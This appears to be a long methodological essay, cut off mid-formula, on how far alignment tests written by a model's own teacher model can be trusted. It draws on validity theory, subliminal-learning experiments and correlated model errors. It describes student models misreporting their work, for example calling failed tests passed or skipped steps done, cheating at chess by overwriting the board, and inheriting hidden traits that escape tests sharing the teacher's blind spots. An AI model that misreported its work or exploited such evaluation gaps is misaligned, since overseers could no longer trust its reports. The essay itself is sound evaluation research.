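# Validity of alignment evaluations written by the model that trained the system being tested

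## Teacher models, model-written tests and the meaning of validity

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves as its developers intend, rather than how much it can do. It might check whether the model deceives its users, sabotages a task or hides its mistakes. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and cite the results when deciding where to deploy it. They increasingly have language models write the test questions, and sometimes the model that writes them also helped train the model being tested.

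A teacher model is a model whose outputs, preference labels or grades developers use to train another model, called the student. A teacher can write a good test for its student, but the test may have the same gaps as the training data. If the teacher's training examples never include a certain kind of lie, its test questions may not either, and the student then passes without being checked for it. How much can be concluded from such a pass is a question about validity, a concept psychologists have debated for about a century.

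### How a teacher shapes a student

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to apply psychological testing to these models, divides training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adapt it to follow instructions and fit human values, typically with a smaller set of human-annotated examples or with human feedback on its answers. A teacher model can take over the human's role in post-training in several ways.

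The most direct method is to have the teacher write example responses. Given a prompt x and the teacher's answer y, training makes the student more likely to give that answer by minimising −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over every token in the answer. The sum treats tokens that express a decision, such as admitting to a failed test, the same as tokens that reflect the teacher's phrasing, so the student learns both.

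With preference labels, the teacher influences the student indirectly. The student, or some other model, produces two responses to a prompt, and the teacher picks the better one. A common method then fits a reward model r, which scores responses and models the probability that the teacher prefers A to B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The student is then trained to produce responses that score highly. It may never be trained on text the teacher wrote, but it still ends up with the teacher's preferences, including any preference for confident-sounding summaries.

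Developers can also have the teacher write synthetic documents, such as articles, stories or discussions, that describe how a well-behaved assistant acts, and then train the student to predict them like any other text. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts tasks, the teacher grades the attempts, and training makes highly graded behaviour more frequent. This process won't remove a fault that the teacher doesn't mark down, and it will make a fault more frequent if the teacher mistakenly grades it highly.

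### The parts of a test

An alignment test has more parts than an exam paper. An invented example, used throughout, illustrates them. A teacher model, T, trained a student model, S, and then wrote 400 scenarios to test whether S misreports its own work.

Somebody first has to define misreporting, including whether an honest oversight counts. The next step is to write the suite, which has 400 items, each consisting of a scenario and a scoring rule. In one item, S has to repair a program and run its tests. A simulated user gives the instructions and later asks how it went, and simulated tools return the output, which includes three failed tests. S fails the item if it tells the user that everything passed. A judge, which may be a person or a model, reads the transcript and applies the rule.

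A model can supply every one of these. Anthropic's tool Bloom, for instance, builds an evaluation suite from a description of the behaviour to test. In the invented example, T wrote the scenarios, but it could also have drafted the definition, played the user, simulated the tool output and judged the transcripts.

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) examined tests of AI agents, mostly of capability, and split the pipeline into task generation, simulation and judgment, each of which brings its own errors. In one set of airline-booking tasks he cites, agents that did nothing passed 38%. In another study, changing the language model that played the user moved agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. He proposes that such losses multiply, so a pipeline that loses 30% of its valid signal in task generation, 20% in simulation and 25% in judgment keeps 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or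 42%. Caban acknowledges that this is a heuristic, and he could not estimate the judgment loss for any of the five benchmark configurations he examined. His caveat about pipelines whose models come from one provider is more useful for assessing a teacher-written suite. The product overstates the remaining signal in such pipelines, because the models may share biases that the separate estimates don't capture.

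One reason to use models to write tests is speed. A person might write a handful of careful agent scenarios in a day, with their files and fake tool output, while a model can draft hundreds. Perez and colleagues used language models to write evaluation questions in bulk as early as 2022.

The number of test items matters in itself when the behaviour is rare. If a model misreports once in a thousand occasions, a suite of 400 items has a 67% chance of catching no failures. A suite needs about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

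Tests also become less useful over time. Questions leak into training data, a problem known as contamination, and a model that has seen them may reproduce remembered answers. Ye and colleagues count leakage and the rapid development of models among the reasons that fixed benchmarks become obsolete. Models can also become too capable for existing tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that researchers worry they are running out of difficult tasks. A model that writes new items on demand helps with both problems. The obvious model to use will often be the strongest one available, and its strength is probably also why the developer chose it as the teacher.

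### What eight failures in 400 can establish

In the invented example, S fails 8 of the 400 scenarios, or 2%. Another 400 of the same kind would give a slightly different count, and a confidence interval allows for this by giving a range of underlying failure rates that fit the count. With the exact binomial method, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to about 3.9%. At the lower rate, eight or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate, eight or fewer would be equally rare.

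That calculation uses only the 8, the 400 and the choice of 95%, so it doesn't account for who wrote the scenarios or what they leave out.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that four fifths of the situations where S could misreport its work resemble T's scenarios, and S fails in 2% of them. The remaining fifth are of a kind that T never writes, perhaps summaries of a job that ran for several days, and S fails in 20% of those. The overall failure rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, well outside the interval. Getting more scenarios from T would narrow the interval without correcting the error. With 4,000 scenarios and 80 failures, it would run from 1.6% to 2.5%, making the developer more confident in an estimate that is less than half the true rate.

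The interval may be too narrow even as a measure of chance, because the method treats the scenarios as independent draws. If T wrote ten variations on each of 40 plots, S will tend to pass or fail all ten variations on a plot, so the 400 scenarios provide less information than 400 independent ones would.

### Validity belongs to an inference

Kearns observes that researchers often equate benchmark results with the ability behind them, describing a good score on mathematics problems as "mathematical reasoning". It is easy to make the same mistake with alignment. The finding that S failed 2% of T's scenarios describes 400 transcripts, assuming the judge graded them correctly. Inferring from this that S rarely misreports its work requires separate support.

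Psychologists call the property that a test aims to measure the construct. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes the American testing profession's standards, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the way people interpret scores for a proposed use. So the same suite can support one conclusion but not another. T's 400 scenarios might be fine for checking that a new version of S is no worse than the last in familiar situations, but poor evidence that S is safe to leave unsupervised.

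The idea goes back to Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, who wrote that one does not validate a test "but only a principle for making inferences". They began with two easier cases. If a trustworthy outside criterion exists, an investigator can correlate scores with it. If the tester can define the whole universe of relevant tasks, sampling from it systematically is enough. T's suite fits neither case. Nobody has a full count of S's misreports in real use, because the successful ones go unnoticed. Nobody has a list of every situation in which S might misreport either, so T's scenarios can't be a systematic sample of those situations and are only a sample of what T produces when asked for scenarios.

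Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for such cases. The investigator sets out a "nomological network" of laws that tie the construct to other constructs and to observable things, then tests the predictions that follow. For misreporting, the network might predict that S fails more often when the truth makes its work look bad, that models which users have caught misreporting do worse on the suite than models which they have not, and that scores do not simply follow programming skill. A failed prediction means that something is wrong with the test, the theory or the experiment. Successful predictions count for more when they concern very different kinds of behaviour, which is a difficulty for a suite written entirely by one author. Agreement among the 400 items does not help much either, since Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency can even lower validity.

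Their remarks on coaching, which they take from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, apply almost exactly to T and S. A test whose scores rise with coaching is still valid if the coaching improves a pupil's actual intellectual work, but it is a poor test if the coaching improves only test-taking. T coached S and then wrote the test. A low failure rate could mean that S learned to report its work truthfully, or that it learned to handle the sort of situation T tends to write about. T's own items are poorly suited to distinguishing these two explanations.

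Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that the various types of validity are really one overall judgment about what scores mean and how people may use them. He named two main threats to validity, which he thought were present in every assessment.

Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test fails to cover parts of the construct, such as the missing fifth in the example above. It can also affect a whole field's tests. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the European Union's taxonomy of model capabilities and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

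Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. Messick distinguishes irrelevant difficulty, as when a pupil who knows the history does badly on a history test because they read poorly, from irrelevant easiness, as when some pupils already know a passage in a reading test well. Easiness is the main concern with T and S because S has trained on T's prose. If T's scenarios follow a recognisable pattern, S may respond to the pattern rather than the content. The do-nothing agents that passed 38% of the airline tasks are an extreme case of easiness.

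This is hard to apply to T's suite because variance describes differences between test-takers, and T's developer has only one student and one score. To find out whether familiarity with T helps, the developer needs other models to compare with S, preferably some that T had no part in training. With enough of them, the developer can use a method from Cronbach and Meehl to set a rough lower bound on the share of variation that is irrelevant to the construct. If scores on the suite correlated 0.4 with a measure of familiarity that should be irrelevant, at least 16% (0.4 squared) of the reliable variation in scores would be unrelated to the construct.

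What counts as irrelevant also depends on the definition of the construct, and Messick calls the question "tricky and contentious". Suppose S overlooks the three failed tests and reports in good faith that there were no problems. This is a failure if the construct is inaccurate reporting, but if the construct is deception, S was only careless, and counting the mistake makes the score depend partly on skill at reading logs, which is irrelevant to deception.

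Messick lists six aspects of validity for which a tester should either have evidence or justify its absence: content, the processes behind the responses, the structure of the scoring, generalisability, relations with outside measures, and consequences. The scoring structure is easy to forget. Reporting a single 2% failure rate for 400 items treats them as interchangeable. If all eight of S's failures fell among 20 scenarios in which its claims could not be checked against a log, S failed 40% of those, and the average hides the most important result in the suite.

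Messick's framework is so broad that it is hard to finish applying. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a more workable method, which is to write down the argument that leads from the responses to the decision and then check each step. He distinguishes four kinds of inference, which apply to T's suite roughly as follows.

| Inference | What the developer of S has to believe |
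|---|---|
| Scoring | The judge was right about the 8 failures and the 392 passes |
| Generalisation | The 2% would hold over other scenarios of the kind that T writes |
| Extrapolation | Performance on such scenarios reflects what S does in real work |
| Decision | A rate that low is good enough for the planned use |

The interval from 0.9% to 3.9% supports only the generalisation step in the table. Kane's approach is usefully strict, because the interpretation fails if any one step fails, however strong the others are. Its weakness is that the developer writes the argument and can easily leave out an important assumption, such as that T's omissions are unrelated to S's faults.

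Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, think this whole tradition is mistaken. On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity is then a fact about the test and the world, and does not depend on how well anyone has argued for it. They conclude that research should study how the attribute affects the scores, rather than how the attribute correlates with other things.

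The existence condition is hard to meet for a language model. Ye and colleagues use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, with no claim about any inner state, and they note that models' sensitivity to the wording of prompts makes it harder to assume stable traits. But a pattern in the responses can hardly be what causes them. To satisfy Borsboom and colleagues, T's developer would have to claim that something in S, which training can strengthen or weaken, makes S more or less likely to misreport. That is plausible, but a test score alone doesn't establish it. The causal condition can also fail. Kearns found that when researchers apply the standard statistical models of human ability to language models' benchmark scores, the resulting "capabilities" often turn out to be proxies for model size. Those were capability tests, but an alignment suite could fail in the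 same way, with scores that are consistent with one another but track something other than honesty.

The causal view does not replace the others, because T's suite could meet both of the causal view's conditions and still miss a fifth of the ways in which S misreports. A developer who cares about the size of the failure rate therefore still needs to check for Messick's two threats. The rival camps agree that it is useful to change the attribute and see whether the score changes. Cronbach and Meehl recommended this experiment where differences between people are hard to assess by any other means, and they cited a maze test on which patients did worse after brain surgery, although their scores on conventional verbal tests did not fall. Psychologists can seldom alter a trait on purpose, but the developer of S can train a copy of S to misreport and then run the 400 scenarios on the copy.

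## Tracing the teacher's roles and stating the claim to be tested

Before anyone plants a fault in a copy of S, it helps to know which parts of the test came from T and what the developer wants to prove with the score. This is mostly paperwork, and it helps show which of the more laborious checks are worth running.

### A table of who made what

The first step is to make a table with a row for each role in training and testing S. For the invented example, it might look like this.

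| Role | Who filled it | Relation to T | Possible trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | T | Same model | S learns T's phrasing and T's omissions |
| Training grades | T | Same model | Faults that T doesn't mark down survive |
| Behaviour description | Two of the developer's staff | None known | The staff also briefed T for training, so both briefs may share a gap |
| Items | T | Same model | Some kinds of misreporting never come up |
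| Simulated users | T | Same model | The users never ask an awkward follow-up question |
| Scoring rule | T, with edits by staff | Mostly the same model | The rule excuses omissions that T also makes |
| Judge | J, a small model that learned from T's answers | T's student | J prefers wording that it shares with S |

How the models are related matters more than what they are called. J and S learned from the same teacher, so J is not the outsider it appears to be. *Preference Leakage* (2025) covers three cases: the model that wrote the training data is the judge itself, a model derived from the judge, or another member of the judge's family. The table should include family even where no model grades its own work, because judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) gave extra support to answers from other models in their own family.

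An assessor should look for producers that contributed to both training and testing. Here T graded S's attempts during training and then wrote most of the scoring rule. If T wrongly accepts summaries that leave out a skipped check, training rewarded S for writing them and the test will pass them.

### When the developer does not disclose the roles

Public documents fill in some of the training rows. Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European Union's market have had to publish a summary of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They must give information about the models whose outputs they trained on, including outputs used for distillation (training a student on a teacher's answers) and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. They don't have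 to list models that only cleaned or enriched the data, so a teacher that only chose which examples to keep might not appear. Companies can also complete the form without saying who wrote or judged their tests.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the sources of synthetic data. OpenAI says that unnamed specialised internal and third-party models may also have generated examples for purposes including safety and evaluation. An assessor can't tell from this which model generated which data. Other models may have no summary at all. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, lists 80 summaries that its researchers found and 46 models for which they believe the law requires a summary but could find none.

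An outsider can also look for traces of the teacher in the student's writing. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) reported that grammatical patterns identify a teacher better than the overall similarity between its answers and the student's. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed this into a method that needs only text in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. They give the student and a list of candidate teachers the same prompts, replace each word of the answers with its part of speech, and count runs of three to five tags. From these counts they build a profile of each candidate, dropping patterns that all the candidates use about equally. They then check whether the student is closer to one candidate than expected from the distances among the candidates. With 200 prompts and ten candidates, the method correctly picked DeepSeek-R1 for all twelve public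 models descended from its distilled students, even though all twelve had since been trained further.

A match is useful evidence, but failing to find one is weak evidence. The true teacher has to be on the list of candidates, closely related candidates make the result less clear, and Jang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can make an earlier teacher unrecoverable. Their method also looks for a teacher whose answers the student copied, so it may well miss one that only graded the student's attempts and gave it no sentences to imitate.

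Where a role remains unknown, the assessor should write "unknown" in the table and reason as if T had filled it. If that assumption is wrong, the assessor will do some unnecessary testing. If the assessor instead wrongly assumed that T had not filled the role, they would count T's agreement with itself as independent support.

### Overlap between training scenarios and test items

Even if the table is complete, it can miss an important overlap. Suppose T wrote training scenarios from a template in which an agent finishes a job, a check fails, and a hurried user asks for a summary. If T later used the same template for the test, S may have been trained on that plot many times, even if the test item itself never appeared in training.

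*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts Kane's approach to machine-learning benchmarks. Its first condition for generalising from a score is that the test data be independent of the model. It allows some dependence, although the margin of error may then be much wider. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) notes that a result can be good evidence of performance on further items from the same template but little evidence of performance on open-ended professional work. Reynolds suggests repeating the test with another family of templates.

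To look for overlap, an assessor can work from the prompts to the texts:

1. Obtain the prompts, templates and behaviour descriptions that T received for both jobs, and compare them. Shared instructions are the clearest sign.
2. Mask names, numbers and file paths in the training scenarios and test items, then search for long runs of identical words.
3. For each test item, find the training scenario closest in meaning, using a model unrelated to T, and have a person read the closest pairs. This can catch templates that T has reworded.
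4. Report S's failures separately for items with and without a match.

In the invented example, suppose 240 of the 400 items match a training template and 160 don't. S fails one of the matched items (0.4%) and seven of the others (4.4%). If the eight failures were spread at random over the 400 items, the chance of seven or more falling among the unmatched 160 would be less than 1%. The 2% average would then be low largely because S had practised many of the plots. The unmatched items may instead be harder, which the developer can investigate by giving both groups to a model that T did not train.

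It is better to prevent the problem by setting aside some template families before training and using them only for tests. This removes the benefit of having trained on the tested families, but T still wrote the reserved templates, so any situation that T never generates will be missing from them too.

### Four claims about S

The second step, taken before anyone sees the score, is to write down what it should establish. In *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators, Cook and Hatala (2016) recommend testing the most doubtful assumptions first. The table below lists the assumptions behind four claims about S, using Kane's chain from the observed responses to the decision.

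| Claim | Scoring | Generalisation | Extrapolation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S has a particular fault | The failed transcripts really show it | It recurs when S repeats the item | S would also do it outside a simulation | The fault is worth fixing |
| S is better than its predecessor | The judge treats both models alike | The gap is larger than chance would produce | Familiarity with T doesn't explain the gap, and S is no worse in situations that T left out | The predecessor is a sensible standard |
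| S fails at under a stated rate in use | The judge misses few failures | There are enough items that aren't variants of one another | The items match the mix of situations in use, and S acts the same when tested | The rate is tolerable, given the harm each failure does |
| S lacks the fault altogether | The judge misses no failures | If S had the fault, items like these would bring it out | No situation outside T's items would bring it out | The developer can afford to be wrong |

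A teacher-written suite works well for showing that S has a particular fault. A person can read all eight transcripts in full, and rerunning the scenarios will show whether the behaviour is stable. The situations T left out don't matter, because the claim doesn't cover them.

Research on image recognition gives some support for comparing S with its predecessor on the same test. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking held. The ranking of S and its predecessor is less secure if T trained only S. If the predecessor failed 24 of T's scenarios and S failed 8, T's coaching could account for some or all of the gap.

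Test items can support a claim about the failure rate in use only if they resemble that use, in the right proportions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the proportion of passes and failures. They recommend calling such a figure an observed frequency rather than a probability, and weighting each category by how often it occurs in real conversations. Weighting would help T's developer if T wrote too many scenarios about failed software tests and too few about missing data, but it can't correct for a category that T left out, because there is no failure rate to weight.

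To show that S lacks the fault altogether, T's items would have to cover every condition that brings it out. No finite suite can guarantee this, whoever writes it, and tests of the most worrying behaviours fall far short. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of behaviours such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They did not find high external validity, meaning good grounds for expecting the same result in deployment, in any of them. They add that researchers may be unable to reach that standard responsibly for the most dangerous behaviours. A more realistic aim is to show that S is less likely to have the fault.

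Developers may also try to strengthen a claim by combining two studies. Suppose a second invented study finds that engineers catch 90% of the errors in S's reports. This doesn't justify multiplying the 2% failure rate by the 10% that engineers miss to claim a rate of 0.2%, because the engineers may have been catching arithmetic slips, while T's scenarios concern failed tests that S reports as passed. Reynolds argues that two well-supported findings form a chain only if the second starts from what the first established, with the same system, population, outcome and conditions, or if separate evidence connects them.

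### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

Suppose the developer suspects another fault, such as a habit of describing skipped steps as done, and before testing estimates a 20% chance that S has it. Suppose also that a model without the fault always passes. An independent suite detects the fault in 80% of the models that have it, and T's suite detects it in 30%. These figures are invented.

Now imagine 1,000 models about which the developer knows as much as it knows about S. The fault is present in 200 and absent from 800. The independent suite catches 160 of the 200, so 840 models pass, and 40 of them have the fault. A pass therefore lowers the chance from 20% to 40/840, or 4.8%. T's suite catches only 60, so 940 pass and 140 of those have the fault. The chance falls only to 14.9%. In general, with a prior chance p and a detection rate d, the chance of a fault after a pass is

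p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If d is zero because the fault lies in a blind spot that T and S share, the chance stays at 20% no matter how many items S passes.

With either suite, a failure raises the chance that a model has the fault to 100%, because only models with the fault can fail in this example. Real suites produce false alarms. If 5% of the models without the fault also failed, a failure would raise the chance to 80% on the independent suite and 60% on T's. But someone can read the transcript of a failure to see whether the alarm was false. A pass can't be checked this way for a scenario that T didn't write, because there is no transcript of it.

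Running more of T's suites may not help much. If each of ten suites had an independent 30% chance of detecting the fault, passing all ten would reduce the chance that the fault is present to about 0.7%. But if all ten leave out the same situations, that chance stays at 14.9%, as it was after the first pass. Reynolds warns more generally that shared data or model lineage can make seemingly independent support dependent.

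The 30% is an assumption, though, and may be too low. A teacher that has graded thousands of S's attempts may be better than any outsider at predicting where S cuts corners. If T's suite detected 90% of such faults, a pass would lower the chance that S has one to 2.4%, which is lower than with the independent suite. Yu and colleagues cite the model-written evaluations of Perez and colleagues as a way to discover new kinds of failure. That supports using models to write test items, but it doesn't show that a teacher has special insight into its own student. Still, a developer looking for faults to fix has good reason to run T's suite early, since it takes few resources and every confirmed failure is useful.

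A pass on T's suite relies on knowledge that T already used in training S. When T recognised a weakness during training, it marked S down, and training made the behaviour rarer. The faults that remain are therefore likely to include a larger share that T doesn't recognise. Suppose T can recognise only a third of them, and its suite catches 90% of that third. Its overall detection rate is then 30%, the figure assumed above. Of the 140 faulty models that pass, about 133 have a fault that T can't recognise. More items written by T would not find these faults, which account for nearly all the remaining risk.

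## Finding what teacher and student both miss

A shared blind spot is a kind of failure that the teacher overlooks both when it trains the student and when it writes the student's tests. The teacher's tests can't reveal it, so an assessor has to work out how it might arise and then look for it in material the teacher didn't produce.

### How one omission reaches both training and testing

In the invented example, S finishes a three-day job and writes a summary. S's notes from the first day list one step as planned, and the summary lists it as done, but the step never ran.

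T has several chances to correct this habit. When it writes example answers, it could include an honest summary of a long job with a missing step. If its examples leave out that situation, S keeps whatever habit it already has. When T grades S's attempts, it could mark the faulty summary down. But if T doesn't check the three days of logs, the work looks complete, and T may reward the faulty summary over an honest one that admits a gap. Finally, T could write a test scenario about a long job, but all 400 scenarios it writes are about other things.

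A test author with different habits from the teacher's would have a fair chance of catching what training missed. The teacher is much less likely to catch it, because a single gap can make it miss the same problem in both training and testing.

T can miss a fault because it doesn't generate the situation that exposes it or because it doesn't detect the fault when shown it, and the remedies differ. In the first case, T might flag the problem if given the logs, and a person can ask it for scenarios about long jobs. In the second, T rates the faulty summary as acceptable, so asking for more scenarios won't help much because T's scoring rule will pass the fault. An assessor can distinguish the two cases by giving T a few known examples to grade.

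S may not have the fault even if T overlooks it, because S may have learned honest reporting elsewhere and apply it to long jobs too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from models of 1 to 3 billion, across 15 language tasks. On test questions that the small teacher got wrong but the larger model could answer after training on correct answers, students trained by the small teacher were still right about 72% of the time. This shows that a student can be right where its teacher is wrong, but the figure doesn't carry over to misreporting, because the tasks had known answers and T need not be weaker than S.

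### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on subliminal learning show that an assessor can't always tell whether T passed on a fault by reading the training data.

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, by training it further or by using a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation). The teacher then produced unrelated material, such as number sequences, code or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers filtered out references to the trait and trained a student on what remained. For comparison, they trained a second student on the same kind of material from a model without the trait. The first student tended to acquire the trait. The researchers tested both preferences for animals and a general tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

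*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment and added politicians, actors and chess moves. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered examples. One student, trained on number sequences from a teacher prompted to favour Donald Trump, named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the comparison student. A simple classifier could barely tell sequences from a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5. But Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals.

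The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same pre-trained base model. In the original experiments, a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports failed attempts to pass three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions. A Qwen student of a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report weak transfer between different base models. They also discuss a related experiment with ordinary written answers, in which traits crossed between models more readily. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which had seemed clean.

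Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each setting and reached a different conclusion. After training on about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with all its weights trained named cats 3% of the time, and a student with the smallest LoRA addition did so 87% of the time. But other ways of keeping a student close to its starting point also strengthened the effect, as did more data. So LoRA isn't the only cause, and a developer can't assume that training is safe because it changes the student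 only slightly.

Later experiments tested behaviour closer to what an alignment test would check. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher's internal activations so that it cheated at a computer chess task, for example by overwriting the board, and then had it generate number sequences. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of comparison teachers. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

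A judge's grades can also pass its traits to a student. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge that preferred a particular animal scored them. The student never saw any text from the judge. Of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, material and animals, 17 showed a clear shift towards the judge's favourite. A typical shift was small, changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student. They also found that judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers could pass these dispositions on to the student's answers.

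The assessor should record the base models of the teacher and student alongside their roles. If the two share a base model, training data that looks clean is weak evidence that the student didn't pick up the teacher's faults.

The experiments don't show that T would write a bad test, because none of them had the teacher write the student's test. The researchers knew which trait to look for and asked about it themselves. The idea that T would leave out a fault it had passed on is an inference. It is reasonable if T classifies the behaviour as normal, but a teacher could also pass on a fault that it can test for.

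A suite that only asks direct questions, or always uses the same set-up, could miss a trait that S shows elsewhere. Feng and colleagues report that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet brought up the teacher's favourite in everyday answers such as stories. Nief and colleagues found that one student named wolves in about 50% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when the system prompt was empty.

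### Separate authors can make the same mistakes

Using items from another author can help with T's blind spots, but how much depends on whether that author overlooks the same things.

Software engineers faced a similar question in the 1980s, when one proposal for making critical software safer was to have several teams write the same program separately and combine the versions' outputs by vote. This works best if the teams' errors are independent. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they are in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Every version gave the right answer on more than 99% of a million test inputs, but two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence would predict.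 As many as eight versions failed on the same input.

One shared fault came from comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. The programmers didn't need to copy from each other to make this mistake, because it arose from the problem itself. Writers of alignment tests could likewise miss the same cases independently, because a scenario about failed software tests is easier to invent than one about a misleading summary of a three-day job.

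Language models have more in common than those students did, since their training data overlaps heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they chose wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

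That measure leaves out how often two models go wrong on the same questions in the first place. Goel and colleagues use one that takes in both, starting from the agreement that luck alone would produce. Suppose two unrelated models are each right on 90% of questions. By chance, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If the results actually match on 91%, the models have closed half the gap between 82% and perfect agreement, and they score 0.5. In general the score is

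(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to every option. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. An assessor who replaces T with a leading model from another company may therefore get less variety than expected.

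### How often two authors miss the same fault

The most convenient measure of how much a second author adds is the correlation coefficient φ (phi). It is calculated from two lists, one per author, that cover the same cases and have a 1 where the author erred and a 0 where it didn't. φ is 0 when one author's errors don't help to predict the other's, and 1 when the two lists are identical.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average φ was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that a panel of n models is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) independent votes, which for these nine is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2.

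*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a higher correlation among three recent leading models, even though they come from different companies. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better, and their average φ was 0.56 on a general dataset and 0.60 on a safety dataset.

Suppose that T and a second author each miss a proportion p of the faults that S might have. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with probability p². When the misses are correlated, the covariance between them is the true joint probability minus p², and φ is that covariance divided by p(1 − p). Rearranging gives the probability that both miss it:

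p² + φp(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives p + φ(1 − p), the chance that the second author misses a fault that T missed. With p = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| φ | Both authors miss the fault | Second author misses it, given that T did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 68% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

The right-hand column is more useful because the faults that T misses are the ones most likely to survive T's training. An independent author would catch 80% of them, while an author with a φ of 0.6 would catch only 32%, even though it misses no more faults overall.

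If T is its own second author, φ is probably close to 1. It might be lower if the developer gave T very different instructions for training and testing, or if random variation in T's output produced a new kind of scenario. The 0.6 for two separate models is only an illustration. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured errors in answering and judging, not which scenarios an author fails to write. Anthropic's experiments with Bloom come closer because they varied the model that writes the scenarios, but measuring φ for omissions would require a list of faults compiled independently of both authors.

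Two authors will rarely miss the same proportion of faults. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates:

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

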